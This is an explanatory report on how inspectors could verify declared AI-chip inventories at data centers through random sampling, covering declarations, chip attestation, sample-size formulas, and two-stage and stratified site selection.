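# Sampling-Based On-Site Inspection of Declared AI Data-Center Inventories

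## Declared chip inventories and what an inspection checks

Sampling-based on-site inspection verifies a list of AI chips without examining every chip. A state or company reports which chips it holds and where they are. Inspectors visit some of the sites, check a random selection of the chips there, and calculate how likely they would have been to notice if many were missing. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors have long used this method. No international body yet inspects AI chips this way, so the closest guides to how a visit would run are published proposals and US export-control rules.

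### Chips, racks and halls

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research organization Epoch AI, covers more than 180 chip models and puts the price of a chip at tens of thousands of dollars. In a typical installation, eight H100s share one server, a few servers fill a rack, and rows of racks fill a hall. Some newer Nvidia systems connect 72 chips in a single rack. All of this equipment is portable, and an owner can unbolt a server, crate it and ship it.

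Enforcing an export rule or an agreement between states requires knowing where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that once a chip has been sold, its new owner can resell it or build it into a larger cluster, and nobody can easily trace or reclaim it. Diversion is the unreported removal of declared chips from their declared place or owner.

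A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for chips bound for any data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The threshold applies across linked buildings as well as within a single building. Enforcing the rule requires some knowledge of which chips are in which buildings, and a treaty that capped each country's computing power would require the same knowledge on a much larger scale.

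### What a declaration has to contain

A declared inventory is the list of accelerators that an owner or state has reported. For an inspector to use it, each entry needs the chip's serial number, its model, the site, the rack that holds it, and the date this information was correct. The serial number distinguishes one chip from thousands of identical ones. Without the rack location, an inspector looking for a particular chip among 10,000 must either search the hall or go where the operator's staff lead.

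The inventory's date matters because operators replace chips that break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year, so a six-month-old list would have about 20 wrong entries even if nobody cheated. The list must also define what counts as one item. Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies in a single package, so counting dies gives twice the total of counting packages.

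For about two years, US regulations contained something close to a legal template for such a list. The Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) program of October 2024 let approved data centers abroad receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the original text of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required operators to report twice a year what they had in their inventory, when each item arrived and who received it, how they were using the computing power, and who their customers were. In January 2025, BIS reduced the required information to the inventory, the arrival dates and, for one class of operator, a customer list, with reports due every 15 July and 15 January.

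The same revision added a second, more demanding duty in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which required a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" each February and August. The accounting had to cover the quantities and types of chips bought, transferred and installed, along with attrition from loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale. Operators also had to let officials review their records on site. None of these texts listed serial numbers or rack positions among the items to report. An inspector with only these reports could have counted the chips in a building but could not have picked one by serial number and asked to see it.

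Those duties no longer apply. The 2025 revision was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. A year later, the law firm Pillsbury concluded from a US Government Accountability Office decision that the scheme still had legal effect. The November 2026 rule rescinded the scheme and removed the Data Center VEU program, according to Holland & Knight and to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A few months earlier, Avellar and Grunewald had pointed to the program's inventory logs as a model that BIS could extend to other chip owners, but BIS would now have to write a new requirement to do so.

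The remaining official records are less detailed. License applications and export filings show quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these count shipments over time, not the chips in a building today. The general US record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Under the new rule, chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license unless they go to US-headquartered companies, and that exemption comes with a reporting requirement. Katten describes the reports as monthly and says the recipient must file them, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The most detailed lists are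 probably the operators' own equipment databases, which an inspection regime would have to standardize and find a way to trust.

### A visit, step by step

An operator might declare a hall with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. Under the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the operator gives the inspectors the export license and end-use statement, the inventory list with serial numbers, a floor layout or rack map, and the shipping and receiving logs before the visit. The operator also names the staff who will accompany them. The inspectors then check the documents for contradictions, such as a listed chip with no record of its arrival.

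The inspectors then draw serial numbers at random from the list. They make the draw themselves because an operator would choose chips that were there. Checking randomly chosen items for a yes-or-no property is called attribute sampling, and the property here is that the declared chip is present and genuine. Because the inspectors draw without regard to the layout, a sample of 200 chips will be scattered over about 186 servers.

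On arrival, the inspectors check the credentials of the people who meet them against the names they received in advance. They then go to each drawn position, find the chip and confirm its identity. Avellar and Grunewald also want them to test that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. These checks are meant to guard against forged labels and replica servers like those US prosecutors described in a 2026 indictment. A drawn chip that is missing, replaced or altered counts as a defect.

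The inspectors photograph what they have verified, with the time and location embedded in the image, and save screenshots of the matching inventory records. In their report, they list the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies, and any explanations or corrections offered, and they state whether follow-up is needed.

The same random draw can work without a visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could name a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This saves the inspectors' travel, and the deadline makes it hard to bring the chip back from another country in time. However, the embassy or consulate needs secure storage and trained staff, and the method provides little evidence of which building the chip came from. Live video tours are also cheaper than visits, but an operator could stage them or show the inspector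 synthetic footage.

### Three ways to identify a chip

Confirming a chip's identity can mean reading the label on the chip or its housing, using software on the server to query the chip for its serial number, or having the chip perform attestation. Attestation is a proof of identity made with a secret key stored inside the chip.

| Check | Must the chip be running? | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
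|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | No | An object bearing the declared number is in the declared place | Whether the object is a working chip, and whether the label belongs to it |
| Serial number read electronically | Yes | The server reports a device with the declared number | Whether someone has altered the software that reports it |
| Attestation | Yes | A chip holding the right secret key has just responded | Whether that chip is in this hall |

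Attestation works by challenge and response. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. A recorded answer fails because the number changes each time. A forger would have to extract the key from a genuine chip, which is much harder than printing a sticker.

The gap in the last row of the table is real, however. A server in the hall could pass the challenge over a network to the genuine chip in another country and send back a valid signature. An on-site inspector can guard against this by having staff disconnect the server from outside networks during the test. Another defense is to time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance to the chip. Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of this timing has worked on H100s and that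 Nvidia is developing its own.

Attestation also depends on the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and knows which key belongs to which serial number. All sides may accept this when a US company made the chips and the inspected data center is in a third country, but it is harder to accept when a state declares chips made by its own industry.

Attestation cannot cover spare chips in a storeroom unless somebody installs them and switches them on. Reading the label on an installed chip usually means opening the server, and in the example above the operator would have to open 186 servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first and using attestation as confirmation, but warn that attestation takes more time and resources. Label checks alone look too weak for a regime that expects determined cheating, because an operator could pass them by putting printed labels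 on objects shaped like chips.

### Correct lists and complete lists

Sampling from the declared inventory tests whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed chips are at their listed locations. It does not test whether the declaration is complete. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, declares 80,000 and keeps the other 20,000 in an undeclared warehouse. Inspectors could examine all 80,000 declared chips and find no discrepancy, because the other 20,000 were never in the pool they sample from.

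Inspectors can catch some omissions from a chip inventory by picking rack positions at random in the halls they visit and checking that the hardware there is on the list. They cannot do this in a building they do not know about, and sites below the reporting threshold do not have to declare their hardware. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on routine facility checks contributed to its failure to detect a clandestine weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

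Evidence that a declaration is complete therefore has to come from someone other than the declaring party. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners for the United States. An inspector could compare it with a declaration and ask about any chip that appears in only one of them. The registry would be hard to keep current. Nvidia's chips reach customers partly through server builders and a few large distributors, but also through a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, where a registry could track them only if re-exporters and foreign governments cooperated. Even a rough estimate of how many chips a company should have at an address is useful, because something has probably gone wrong if the building is too small to hold them.

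### How many chips, and at how many sites

The world's data centers held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to a New York Times article that cites Epoch AI and is quoted in *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter. The article's projection that this number would double roughly every nine months, which implies about 27 million chips by the end of November, is probably too high. The nine-month doubling that Epoch AI reported in October refers to the computing power of newly sold chips, which grows faster than their number because each new generation is more powerful. For instance, the number of Google's TPU chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

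For the same reason, the number of chips differs from the total in "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power. The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in that third quarter amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, an estimate that predates the 20 million figure. An inspector needs the number of chips because the declared inventory lists chips.

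Nobody has counted these chips directly. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by splitting the company's revenue by chip model and dividing by estimated prices. The margins of error are wide even for old hardware. For the A100 in the first quarter of 2022, the central estimate is 147,645 units, with a 90% range from 113,423 to 191,482. Sales figures also don't show how many chips have since failed or gone out of use, and Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts between three and six years. It estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

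The number of sites is far less certain. Epoch AI's databases of data centers and chip clusters cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, so counting their entries would not give a world total. Twenty million chips would fill 200 sites if the average site held 100,000 chips, or 20,000 sites if it held 1,000. Known sites vary widely in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

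This uncertainty limits how well an inspector can use world totals to check whether declarations are complete. Even a 5% error in a stock of 20 million is a million chips, enough to hide ten undeclared clusters of 100,000 each.

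## How many chips must be checked

The number of checks depends mainly on what the inspectors want to detect. They must choose a goal quantity, which is the smallest diversion the inspection should catch, and a detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one defect if that many chips are missing. The simplest case is a single declared list of chips that are all equally easy to reach.

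The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same problem with containers of nuclear material. Its *Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA, 1982) adopts a zero-acceptance plan, in which one defect in the sample counts as detection, because this minimizes the number of checks. The calculations below follow the same rule and assume that an honest list has no errors.

### The exact calculation

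Suppose three chips on a list of ten are missing, and an inspector checks five at random. There are 252 ways to choose five chips from ten, and 21 of them consist entirely of chips that are present. The inspector therefore has a 21 in 252 chance, or about 8%, of finding nothing wrong. The same kind of counting gives the general rule, which *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) derives in full. If d chips are missing from a list of N, the chance b that n checks find no defect is

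b = C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n chips from N. The detection probability P is 1 − b.

Following the checks one at a time gives the same answer. In a hall of 10,000 declared chips with 100 missing, the first check has a 9,900 in 10,000 chance of selecting a chip that is present. The second has a 9,899 in 9,999 chance, because the inspector won't check the same chip twice, and so on. Multiplying the first 200 of these fractions gives a 13% chance that every checked chip is present, so 200 checks would detect the diversion 87% of the time.

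Reaching 95% confidence takes 294 checks. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard of the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), lists this number in a table for border inspectors looking for pests in plant shipments. The calculation is the same for missing chips as for infested boxes of fruit.

### Two shortcuts

Nobody can rearrange the exact formula to give n directly, so a computer has to search for the right value. A simpler formula comes from pretending that every check has the same chance p of landing on a missing chip, where p is the missing share of the list. The chance that all n checks find a chip in place is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this equal to 1 − P and taking logarithms gives

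n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. To detect a 1% diversion with 90% probability, inspectors need 230 checks, and with 95% probability they need 299. For a 0.1% diversion at 95%, they need about 2,995.

Extra certainty therefore requires fairly few extra checks. Raising the probability of detecting a 1% diversion from 90% to 99% doubles the sample, to 459 checks. Looking for a diversion a tenth as large multiplies the sample by ten.

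The logarithmic formula overestimates the number of checks needed when the sample is a sizable part of the list. IPPC's rule of thumb is to use it only if the sample is below 5% of the total. For a list of 10,000 chips with 10 missing, the formula gives 2,995 checks, but the exact number is 2,588. The exact number is lower because each entry the inspectors rule out leaves fewer places where the missing chips could be, and by the end they have ruled out about a quarter of the list.

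The IAEA's own formula handles this better because it follows the missing chips instead of the checks. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If d missing chips escaped independently, the chance that they all escaped would be that fraction multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

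The manual's example is a store of 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium, with a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items to get that much, so N is 12,000 and d is 75. With b at 5%, the formula gives 470 checks. For the hall with 100 of its 10,000 chips missing, it gives 296, two more than the exact answer.

The small surplus arises because the missing chips' chances of escaping the sample are not quite independent. If one missing chip is left out of the sample, the same number of checks is spread over one fewer chip, so the next missing chip is slightly more likely to be checked. A finer version in the manual corrects for this by replacing N with N − (d − 1)/2, which gives 294 for the hall.

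Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, tested the IAEA formula against the exact one. In every case relevant to nuclear inspection, the exact formula gave the same sample size or one up to three smaller. The difference should also be small for chip lists, which can be much longer than nuclear inventories, because at 95% the manual's correction never removes more than about 1.5 checks before rounding, whatever the list's length. Saving three checks may be worthwhile when each one is expensive, but it hardly matters to an inspector reading a few hundred serial numbers.

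On a short list, calculating with a fraction of a defect can make the sample too small. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger uses the example of 78 items and a goal of 3%, or 2.34 defects. The hypergeometric formula gives 56 checks for 2.34 defects, but an item is either defective or not, and a calculation that uses only whole numbers of defects gives 58. In a later paper with the same title, Wendelberger (2022) warns that the approximations auditors use can give samples that are too small as well as too large. An inspector at a small site can avoid checking too few chips by rounding the number of missing chips down before calculating.

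### A share or a fixed number

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips hardly depends on the length of the list. In the IPPC's table, detecting a 1% defect rate with 95% confidence takes 258 checks on a list of 1,000 and 298 on a list of 100,000. Wendelberger's sample sizes for nuclear stores are the same for any list between 15,000 and 10 million items: 99 checks to detect a 3% defect rate, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%. This is because, if 1% of the chips are missing, a randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of being missing however long the list is.

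However, the longer the list, the more chips 1% represents. Checking 299 chips would probably reveal the loss of 100 from a hall of 10,000, but it would be no more likely to reveal the loss of 200,000 from the world's stock of about 20 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to verify that nobody is assembling large quantities of them into undeclared clusters. Because a secret cluster requires a certain number of chips, whatever percentage of a country's holdings they make up, the goal for these checks should be stated as a number of chips.

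If a fixed number of chips don't match the declaration, their share p shrinks as the stock grows, and the sample has to grow in proportion to the stock. The table uses the logarithmic formula and a 95% detection probability.

| Chips on the list | Checks to detect 1% missing | Chips missing at 1% | Checks to detect 10,000 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 299 | 1,000 | 29 |
| 1 million | 299 | 10,000 | 299 |
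| 10 million | 299 | 100,000 | 2,995 |
| 20 million | 299 | 200,000 | 5,990 |

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence requires a sample of three times the length of the list divided by the number of missing chips. The 5,990 checks needed for the whole world's stock of 20 million chips would cover only about one chip in 3,300. The required sample grows quickly if inspectors want to detect a smaller number of missing chips. To detect 750, roughly the number of H100s at which the new BIS rule requires a license, they would need about 80,000 checks for the same stock.

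*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes detecting forbidden AI training runs by inspecting randomly chosen chips. Inspectors would confirm each chip's serial number and read the records it had saved of its own activity. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run as large as the one behind Google's PaLM language model within 30 days, they would need to inspect around 3% of an owner's chips each year. That is 29 chips for an owner with 1,000, about 2,980 for an owner with 100,000, and about 299,000 for an owner with 10 million.

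All these figures assume that the chips are equally powerful. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the IAEA's usual formula makes a similar assumption, that every item contains the same amount of nuclear material, which is rarely quite true. Suppose half the chips on a list of 10,000 are four times as powerful as the rest, and the goal is to detect the loss of 1% of the total computing power. A diverter could take that much by removing 250 of the weaker chips or 63 of the stronger ones. The inspectors have to plan for 63, which requires 465 checks by the IAEA formula instead of the 296 they would need if all the chips were alike.

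### When a check can miss a fake

The calculation so far assumes that checking a missing chip always reveals that it is missing. This is reasonable for an empty slot, but an owner who expects inspectors will probably put a substitute in the slot. Let q be the probability that checking a substitute exposes it. A random check lands on a substitute with probability p, so it finds a defect with probability pq. The inspector can use the same logarithmic formula with pq in place of p.

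If q is 0.5, a 1% diversion is as hard to detect as a 0.5% diversion would be if q were 1. For a 95% chance of detecting it, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. For a 0.1% diversion, they need about 5,990 instead of 2,995. The IPPC's tables also multiply the infestation level by the "efficacy of detection", for which the standard gives 80% as an example. With q at 0.8, the 299 checks become 373. Shavit's formula includes a similar factor because a chip used in a forbidden training run might not have saved a record of it. At the saving rate Shavit assumes, a chip has about a 95% chance of saving at least one record in 30 days.

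A more reliable check is therefore worth paying for if it raises the cost per chip by a smaller factor than it raises q, the probability of exposing a substitute. If reading a label exposes half of all substitutes and attestation exposes nearly all, attestation is the better choice as long as it costs less than about twice as much per chip. These values are hypothetical, because q for a label check depends on how good the forgeries are.

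Multiplying p by q also assumes that each substitute has a separate chance of fooling the inspector. That would be true if, say, half of the fakes had crude labels and the other half had perfect ones. But an owner who orders 100 fakes will probably get them all from the same workshop, and an inspector who can't recognize one won't recognize the other 99. If there is a 50% chance that the inspector can recognize every fake and a 50% chance that he can recognize none, 598 checks give a detection probability of just under 50%. Checking all 10,000 chips would raise it only to 50%.

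For nuclear inspection, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann assume in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* that an instrument's errors are systematic, so it can miss every defect in the sample for the same reason. A larger sample can then reach the target probability of detection only if the instrument's chance of recognizing a defect is higher than that target. Otherwise the inspectors need a better instrument. Nuclear inspectors therefore plan separate samples for large and small defects and use more accurate instruments for the small ones.

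Avellar and Grunewald recommend a two-step check that combines label checks with attestation, the stronger test. If inspectors attest only the chips whose labels look suspicious, they will never attest the good forgeries. They must also attest a random sample of the chips whose labels look fine, and the formulas above give the size of that sample. For a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 1% of the chips behind perfect labels, inspectors would have to attest 299 chips, no matter how many labels they had read.

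### What 95% confidence means

Suppose inspectors check 299 chips and find every one genuine and in place. Reports of such results often use the phrase "95% confidence". For example, when an inventory sample is clean, Los Alamos National Laboratory states with 95% confidence that at least 97% of the items are good, according to Wendelberger.

The 95% means that the method would catch 95 out of 100 owners who had removed 1% of their chips. It would be a mistake to read it as a 95% probability that the owner has not diverted 1% of the chips. IPPC's standard defines confidence correctly, but a page later it wrongly describes confidence as the probability that the infestation is below the permitted level.

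To say how likely a diversion is after a clean sample, inspectors need an estimate of how likely it was beforehand. Suppose they visit 1,000 halls and make 299 checks in each. If the owners of 10 halls have diverted 1% of their chips, the inspectors will on average catch 9.5 of them, and only about one in 2,000 clean results will be wrong. If the owners of 900 halls have done so, on average about 45 of them will pass along with the 100 honest ones, and about 31% of the clean results will be wrong.

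A clean sample is much weaker evidence against smaller diversions. In a hall of 10,000 chips, 299 checks would almost certainly detect a diversion of 500 chips, but they have about a 26% chance of detecting a diversion of 10 and a 3% chance of detecting a diversion of one.

### Making the draw random

The formulas require every chip on the list to be equally likely to be selected. IPPC distinguishes random sampling, which uses a tool such as a random number table, from haphazard sampling, in which the inspector picks items without any system. Haphazard choices can seem random to the inspector but follow an unconscious pattern. An inspector choosing chips by eye might favor racks near the aisle and servers at chest height, and an owner who noticed this could remove chips from the top of the back row.

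Checking at regular intervals can also fail. Suppose the 10,000 chips are in servers of eight, and the inspector checks every 32nd chip from a random starting point. This gives at least 312 checks, more than the 299 needed for a 1% diversion. But because 32 is a multiple of eight, the inspector always checks the same slot in a server. An owner who removed the chip in the eighth slot from 100 servers would have only a one in eight chance of being caught.

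The owner must not know the selection in advance. An owner who knew which 299 chips the inspectors would check could keep those, sell the other 9,701 and pass the inspection.

The owner must also finalize the list before inspectors draw the sample. Otherwise, he can report that a missing chip failed last week and has already been scrapped. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a procedure to prevent this in audits of digital data. The owner first sends several independent servers a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, which would no longer match if anyone altered the item. A random number from a public network, which publishes a new one every three seconds, then determines the sample. Nobody can predict the number, and anyone can later check that the owner revealed the right items.

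The same procedure could work for a list of chips, and it would reassure an inspected state that the inspectors had not chosen particular racks in order to spy on them. In a physical inspection, however, the owner can see the public random number as soon as the inspectors do, so the inspectors should already be in the hall when it appears.

Inspectors also need a firm rule about chips the owner can't or won't show them. Karamuk and colleagues count any selected item that the owner fails to reveal as a failure. Without a similar rule for chips, an owner could claim that a rack he didn't want inspected was under maintenance and ask for another draw. An owner who has diverted enough chips to face a 95% chance of detection in one draw has a 5% chance of escaping, but this rises to 23% if he can take five draws and keep the one he likes best. Under the IPPC's standard, it is unacceptable to repeat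 a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result, and a new sample is allowed only for technical reasons, such as a suspected sampling mistake.

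## Choosing sites first and chips second

The formulas so far treat every chip on a list as equally easy to reach, which is reasonable inside one hall. When the list covers many halls, reaching a chip usually takes far more work than checking it. Inspectors have to review each site's documents, travel there, get past security and write a report afterwards, whether they check five chips or 500.

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that confirming a chip's identity and checking it for tampering takes under ten minutes of staff time. That estimate is for chips that owners have mailed in, and an installed chip would take longer. At ten minutes per chip, two inspectors could check 100 chips in a little over eight hours.

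Staff who can make the visits are scarce. BIS asked for money in its fiscal year 2027 budget request to increase its export control officers abroad from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. CNAS reports that BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, a tenth of them before the goods had shipped. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but too labor-intensive to be routine, and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

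Two-stage sampling keeps the number of visits down. Inspectors first draw a sample of sites, then a sample of chips within each chosen site.

### One draw across 3,000 sites

In a hypothetical example, a regime covers 3,000 sites with 1,000 chips each. Of these 3 million chips, 3,000 are missing, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. The example assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip they check for is missing.

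If the inspectors draw chips from the whole list without regard to site, the logarithmic formula gives 2,302 checks, which is less than one per site. Each draw has a 2,999 in 3,000 chance of missing any particular site, so a site has about a 46% chance of being missed by all 2,302. The inspectors would have to visit the other 54% of sites, about 1,607, to check an average of 1.4 chips at each. That is more visits than the number of end-use checks BIS made in all of 2021.

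### The two-stage formula

A visit finds a defect only if two things happen. The site must be one from which chips are missing, and the chips checked there must include a missing one. Let f be the share of sites that are affected, and D the chance that the checks at an affected site find a defect. Each visit to a randomly chosen site then has a chance of f × D of finding one. If the inspectors make v visits, the detection probability is

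P = 1 − (1 − fD)^v

and the number of visits needed is

v = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − fD)

To calculate D, apply the single-list formula to one site. If k of the site's M chips are missing and the inspectors check m of the M, D is 1 − C(M − k, m) / C(M, m), or roughly 1 − (1 − k/M)^m.

*Optimal Sampling Strategy for Probability Estimation* (Ma, Leibowicz and Hasenbein, 2024) derives the same product for US border inspectors, who choose shipping containers at random and then check some of the boxes inside for pests. Veterinarians also use two-stage formulas. In *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, a design for animal disease surveys across India, the sites are villages and the items are animals.

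Now suppose that the 3,000 missing chips come from 300 of the sites, with 10 missing at each, so the share f is 10%. If inspectors check 100 chips per visit, D is about 65%, and each visit has a 6.5% chance of finding a defect. The formula gives 35 visits, or 36 with the rougher version of D. An exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors never visiting the same site twice, gives 34. With only 30 checks per visit, D falls to 26% and the inspectors need 86 visits.

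Both plans require much less travel than the simple draw. The one with 86 visits involves 2,580 checks, only 12% more than the simple draw, at about a twentieth of the sites.

### Where the missing chips are

The savings depend on an assumption about how the missing chips are spread across sites. If someone has completely emptied three of the 3,000 sites, the number of checks per visit hardly matters, because the first check at an emptied site finds a defect and checks at other sites find none. Inspectors must visit 1,607 sites to have a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the three.

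The table gives the exact number of visits needed for a 90% detection probability. In every row, 3,000 chips are missing.

| How the chips are missing | Visits with 30 checks each | Visits with 100 checks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of 3,000 sites | 76 | 22 |
| 10 at each of 300 sites | 86 | 34 |
| 100 at each of 30 sites | 230 | 221 |
| 1,000 at each of 3 sites | 1,607 | 1,607 |

The simple draw also reaches 1,607 sites, because it has the same 90% chance of finding a defect however the missing chips are spread. If three sites have been emptied, it must reach enough sites to have that chance of including one of them. The two-stage plan needs fewer visits because it gives up that protection. Its 34 visits have only a 3.4% chance of finding one of three emptied sites.

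Designers of a two-stage inspection must therefore decide how concentrated a diversion they want to detect, in addition to setting a goal quantity of 3,000 chips. Ausvet's *2-Stage surveys for demonstration of freedom*, an online calculator for animal disease surveys, requires users to enter both the share of herds that would be infected and the share of animals infected within each of them. Veterinarians can estimate these shares from how the disease spreads. Inspection designers can't estimate concentration this way, because whoever diverts the chips chooses how many sites to take them from, whether three or 300.

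Inspectors need the same care when reporting results. After 34 clean visits, they can say that if 10 chips had been missing from each of 300 sites, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting the loss. Saying only that they would have detected the loss of 3,000 chips would claim far more than they tested.

When few chips are missing per site, inspectors need more visits if their checks sometimes miss a fake. If each check has an independent 50% chance of exposing a fake, they need 56 visits instead of 34 to detect the substitution of 10 fakes at each of 300 sites. At a site where all 1,000 chips are fakes, 100 such checks would still almost certainly expose one. As with a single list, these results don't hold if the fakes are all equally good, because the checks are then not independent.

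### More sites or more chips per site

With a fixed budget, inspectors have to choose between visiting more sites and checking more chips at each. The right balance depends on how much a visit costs compared with a check. If a check costs one unit and a visit costs 100 units before any checks, detecting 10 missing chips at each of 300 sites costs 11,180 units with 30 checks per visit, 6,800 with 100, and 9,200 with 300. If a visit costs only 10 units before any checks, 30 checks per visit becomes slightly cheaper than 100.

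The next table compares three ways to use about 6,800 units when a visit uses as many units as 100 checks. For each, it gives the probability of detection under three ways in which 3,000 chips could be missing.

| Plan | 1 missing at every site | 10 missing at each of 300 sites | 3 sites emptied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 visits, 3 checks each | 18% | 18% | 6.5% |
| 34 visits, 100 checks each | 97% | 90% | 3.4% |
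| 6 visits, all 1,000 chips checked | 100% | 47% | 0.6% |

Checking every chip at a few sites works best when chips are missing almost everywhere, while visiting more sites works best when a few sites have lost many chips. However, at this budget even the plan with the most visits would probably miss three emptied sites and would be poor at detecting anything else. Inspectors worried about emptied sites need many more visits or another way to find out which sites to visit.

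Ma and colleagues' findings look more favorable to visiting many sites. US border inspectors currently open two containers a week of each type of cargo at each port, and check enough boxes to have a 95% chance of finding a pest if 10% of the boxes carry one. Across a wide range of assumptions, they would do better to open more containers and check fewer boxes in each. The advantage grows when infested boxes tend to occur together, because a second box from the same container then adds less information.

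Two differences limit how far this applies to chips. The border program estimates what share of containers carry pests, whereas a chip inspection tries to find at least one defect. More importantly, opening another container at the port adds almost nothing to the border inspectors' work beyond the time spent on its boxes, but planners of a chip inspection must account for the cost of travel, which favors more checks per visit.

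Their criticism of the 95% target for each container does carry over. They call the target essentially arbitrary because the program's purpose is to learn about the whole flow of cargo, not any one container. In the chip example, inspectors would need 258 checks per visit to have a 95% chance of detecting a 10-chip shortfall at each affected site they visited. They would then need only 23 visits, but the total cost would rise from 6,800 units to about 8,200.

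A survey of cattle in Cameroon shows how planners can account for the cost of travel. For *A Cross-Sectional, Population-Based, Seroepidemiological Study of Rift Valley Fever*, researchers assumed that sampling a herd cost 12 times as much as sampling an animal, and calculated a target of 88 herds with 15 animals each. In surveys of this kind, which estimate how common a disease is, the best number of animals per herd rises with the square root of the relative cost of reaching a herd. Quadrupling the ratio to 48 to 1 would therefore have doubled the target to about 30 animals per herd.

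Inspectors can also do a quick check of everything and a slow check of a sample. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal for private auditors of chip exports, recommends visiting data centers at random, confirming that the number of servers is as expected, and choosing a few servers for closer inspection. A site with 1,000 chips, eight to a server, has only 125 servers, so counting them all is easy. Los Alamos National Laboratory does something similar with nuclear material, according to Wendelberger. Staff confirm that every item outside one vault is present, and measure only a random sample of those without a tamper-indicating seal. At a chip site, the count would reveal missing servers, but finding replicas or servers with chips removed would require closer inspection.

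### Dividing the list into strata

Inspectors can divide the list into groups of similar sites or chips, called strata, and sample each group separately. A stratum might contain all the sites of one owner, all the sites of a certain size, or all the chips of one model.

The IAEA manual shows that an owner can't lower the chance of detection by taking a few chips from each stratum if inspectors choose each stratum's sample size as though the whole goal quantity might be missing there. Suppose the accepted chance of missing the diversion is 5%. If the owner takes half the goal quantity from one stratum, the chance of missing it there is the square root of 5%, or about 22%. If he takes the other half from a second stratum, the chance of missing that is also about 22%. The chance that both samples miss is 22% of 22%, which is again about 5%. The same holds for any other split, as long as a defect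 in any stratum counts as detection.

The manual's example is a uranium fuel plant with seven strata and a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. In one scenario, a diverter takes 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and the rest from three others. The sample from each of the two largest strata has about a 30% chance of missing the diversion there, but the chance that all the samples miss is only 4.4%.

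Stratifying by chip model can save a lot of checks. For the earlier list of 10,000 chips, half of them four times as powerful as the rest, inspectors who drew from the whole list needed 465 checks. Inspectors who sample the two models separately need only 293, 233 of the powerful chips and 60 of the weaker ones, because they no longer check weak chips as often as powerful ones.

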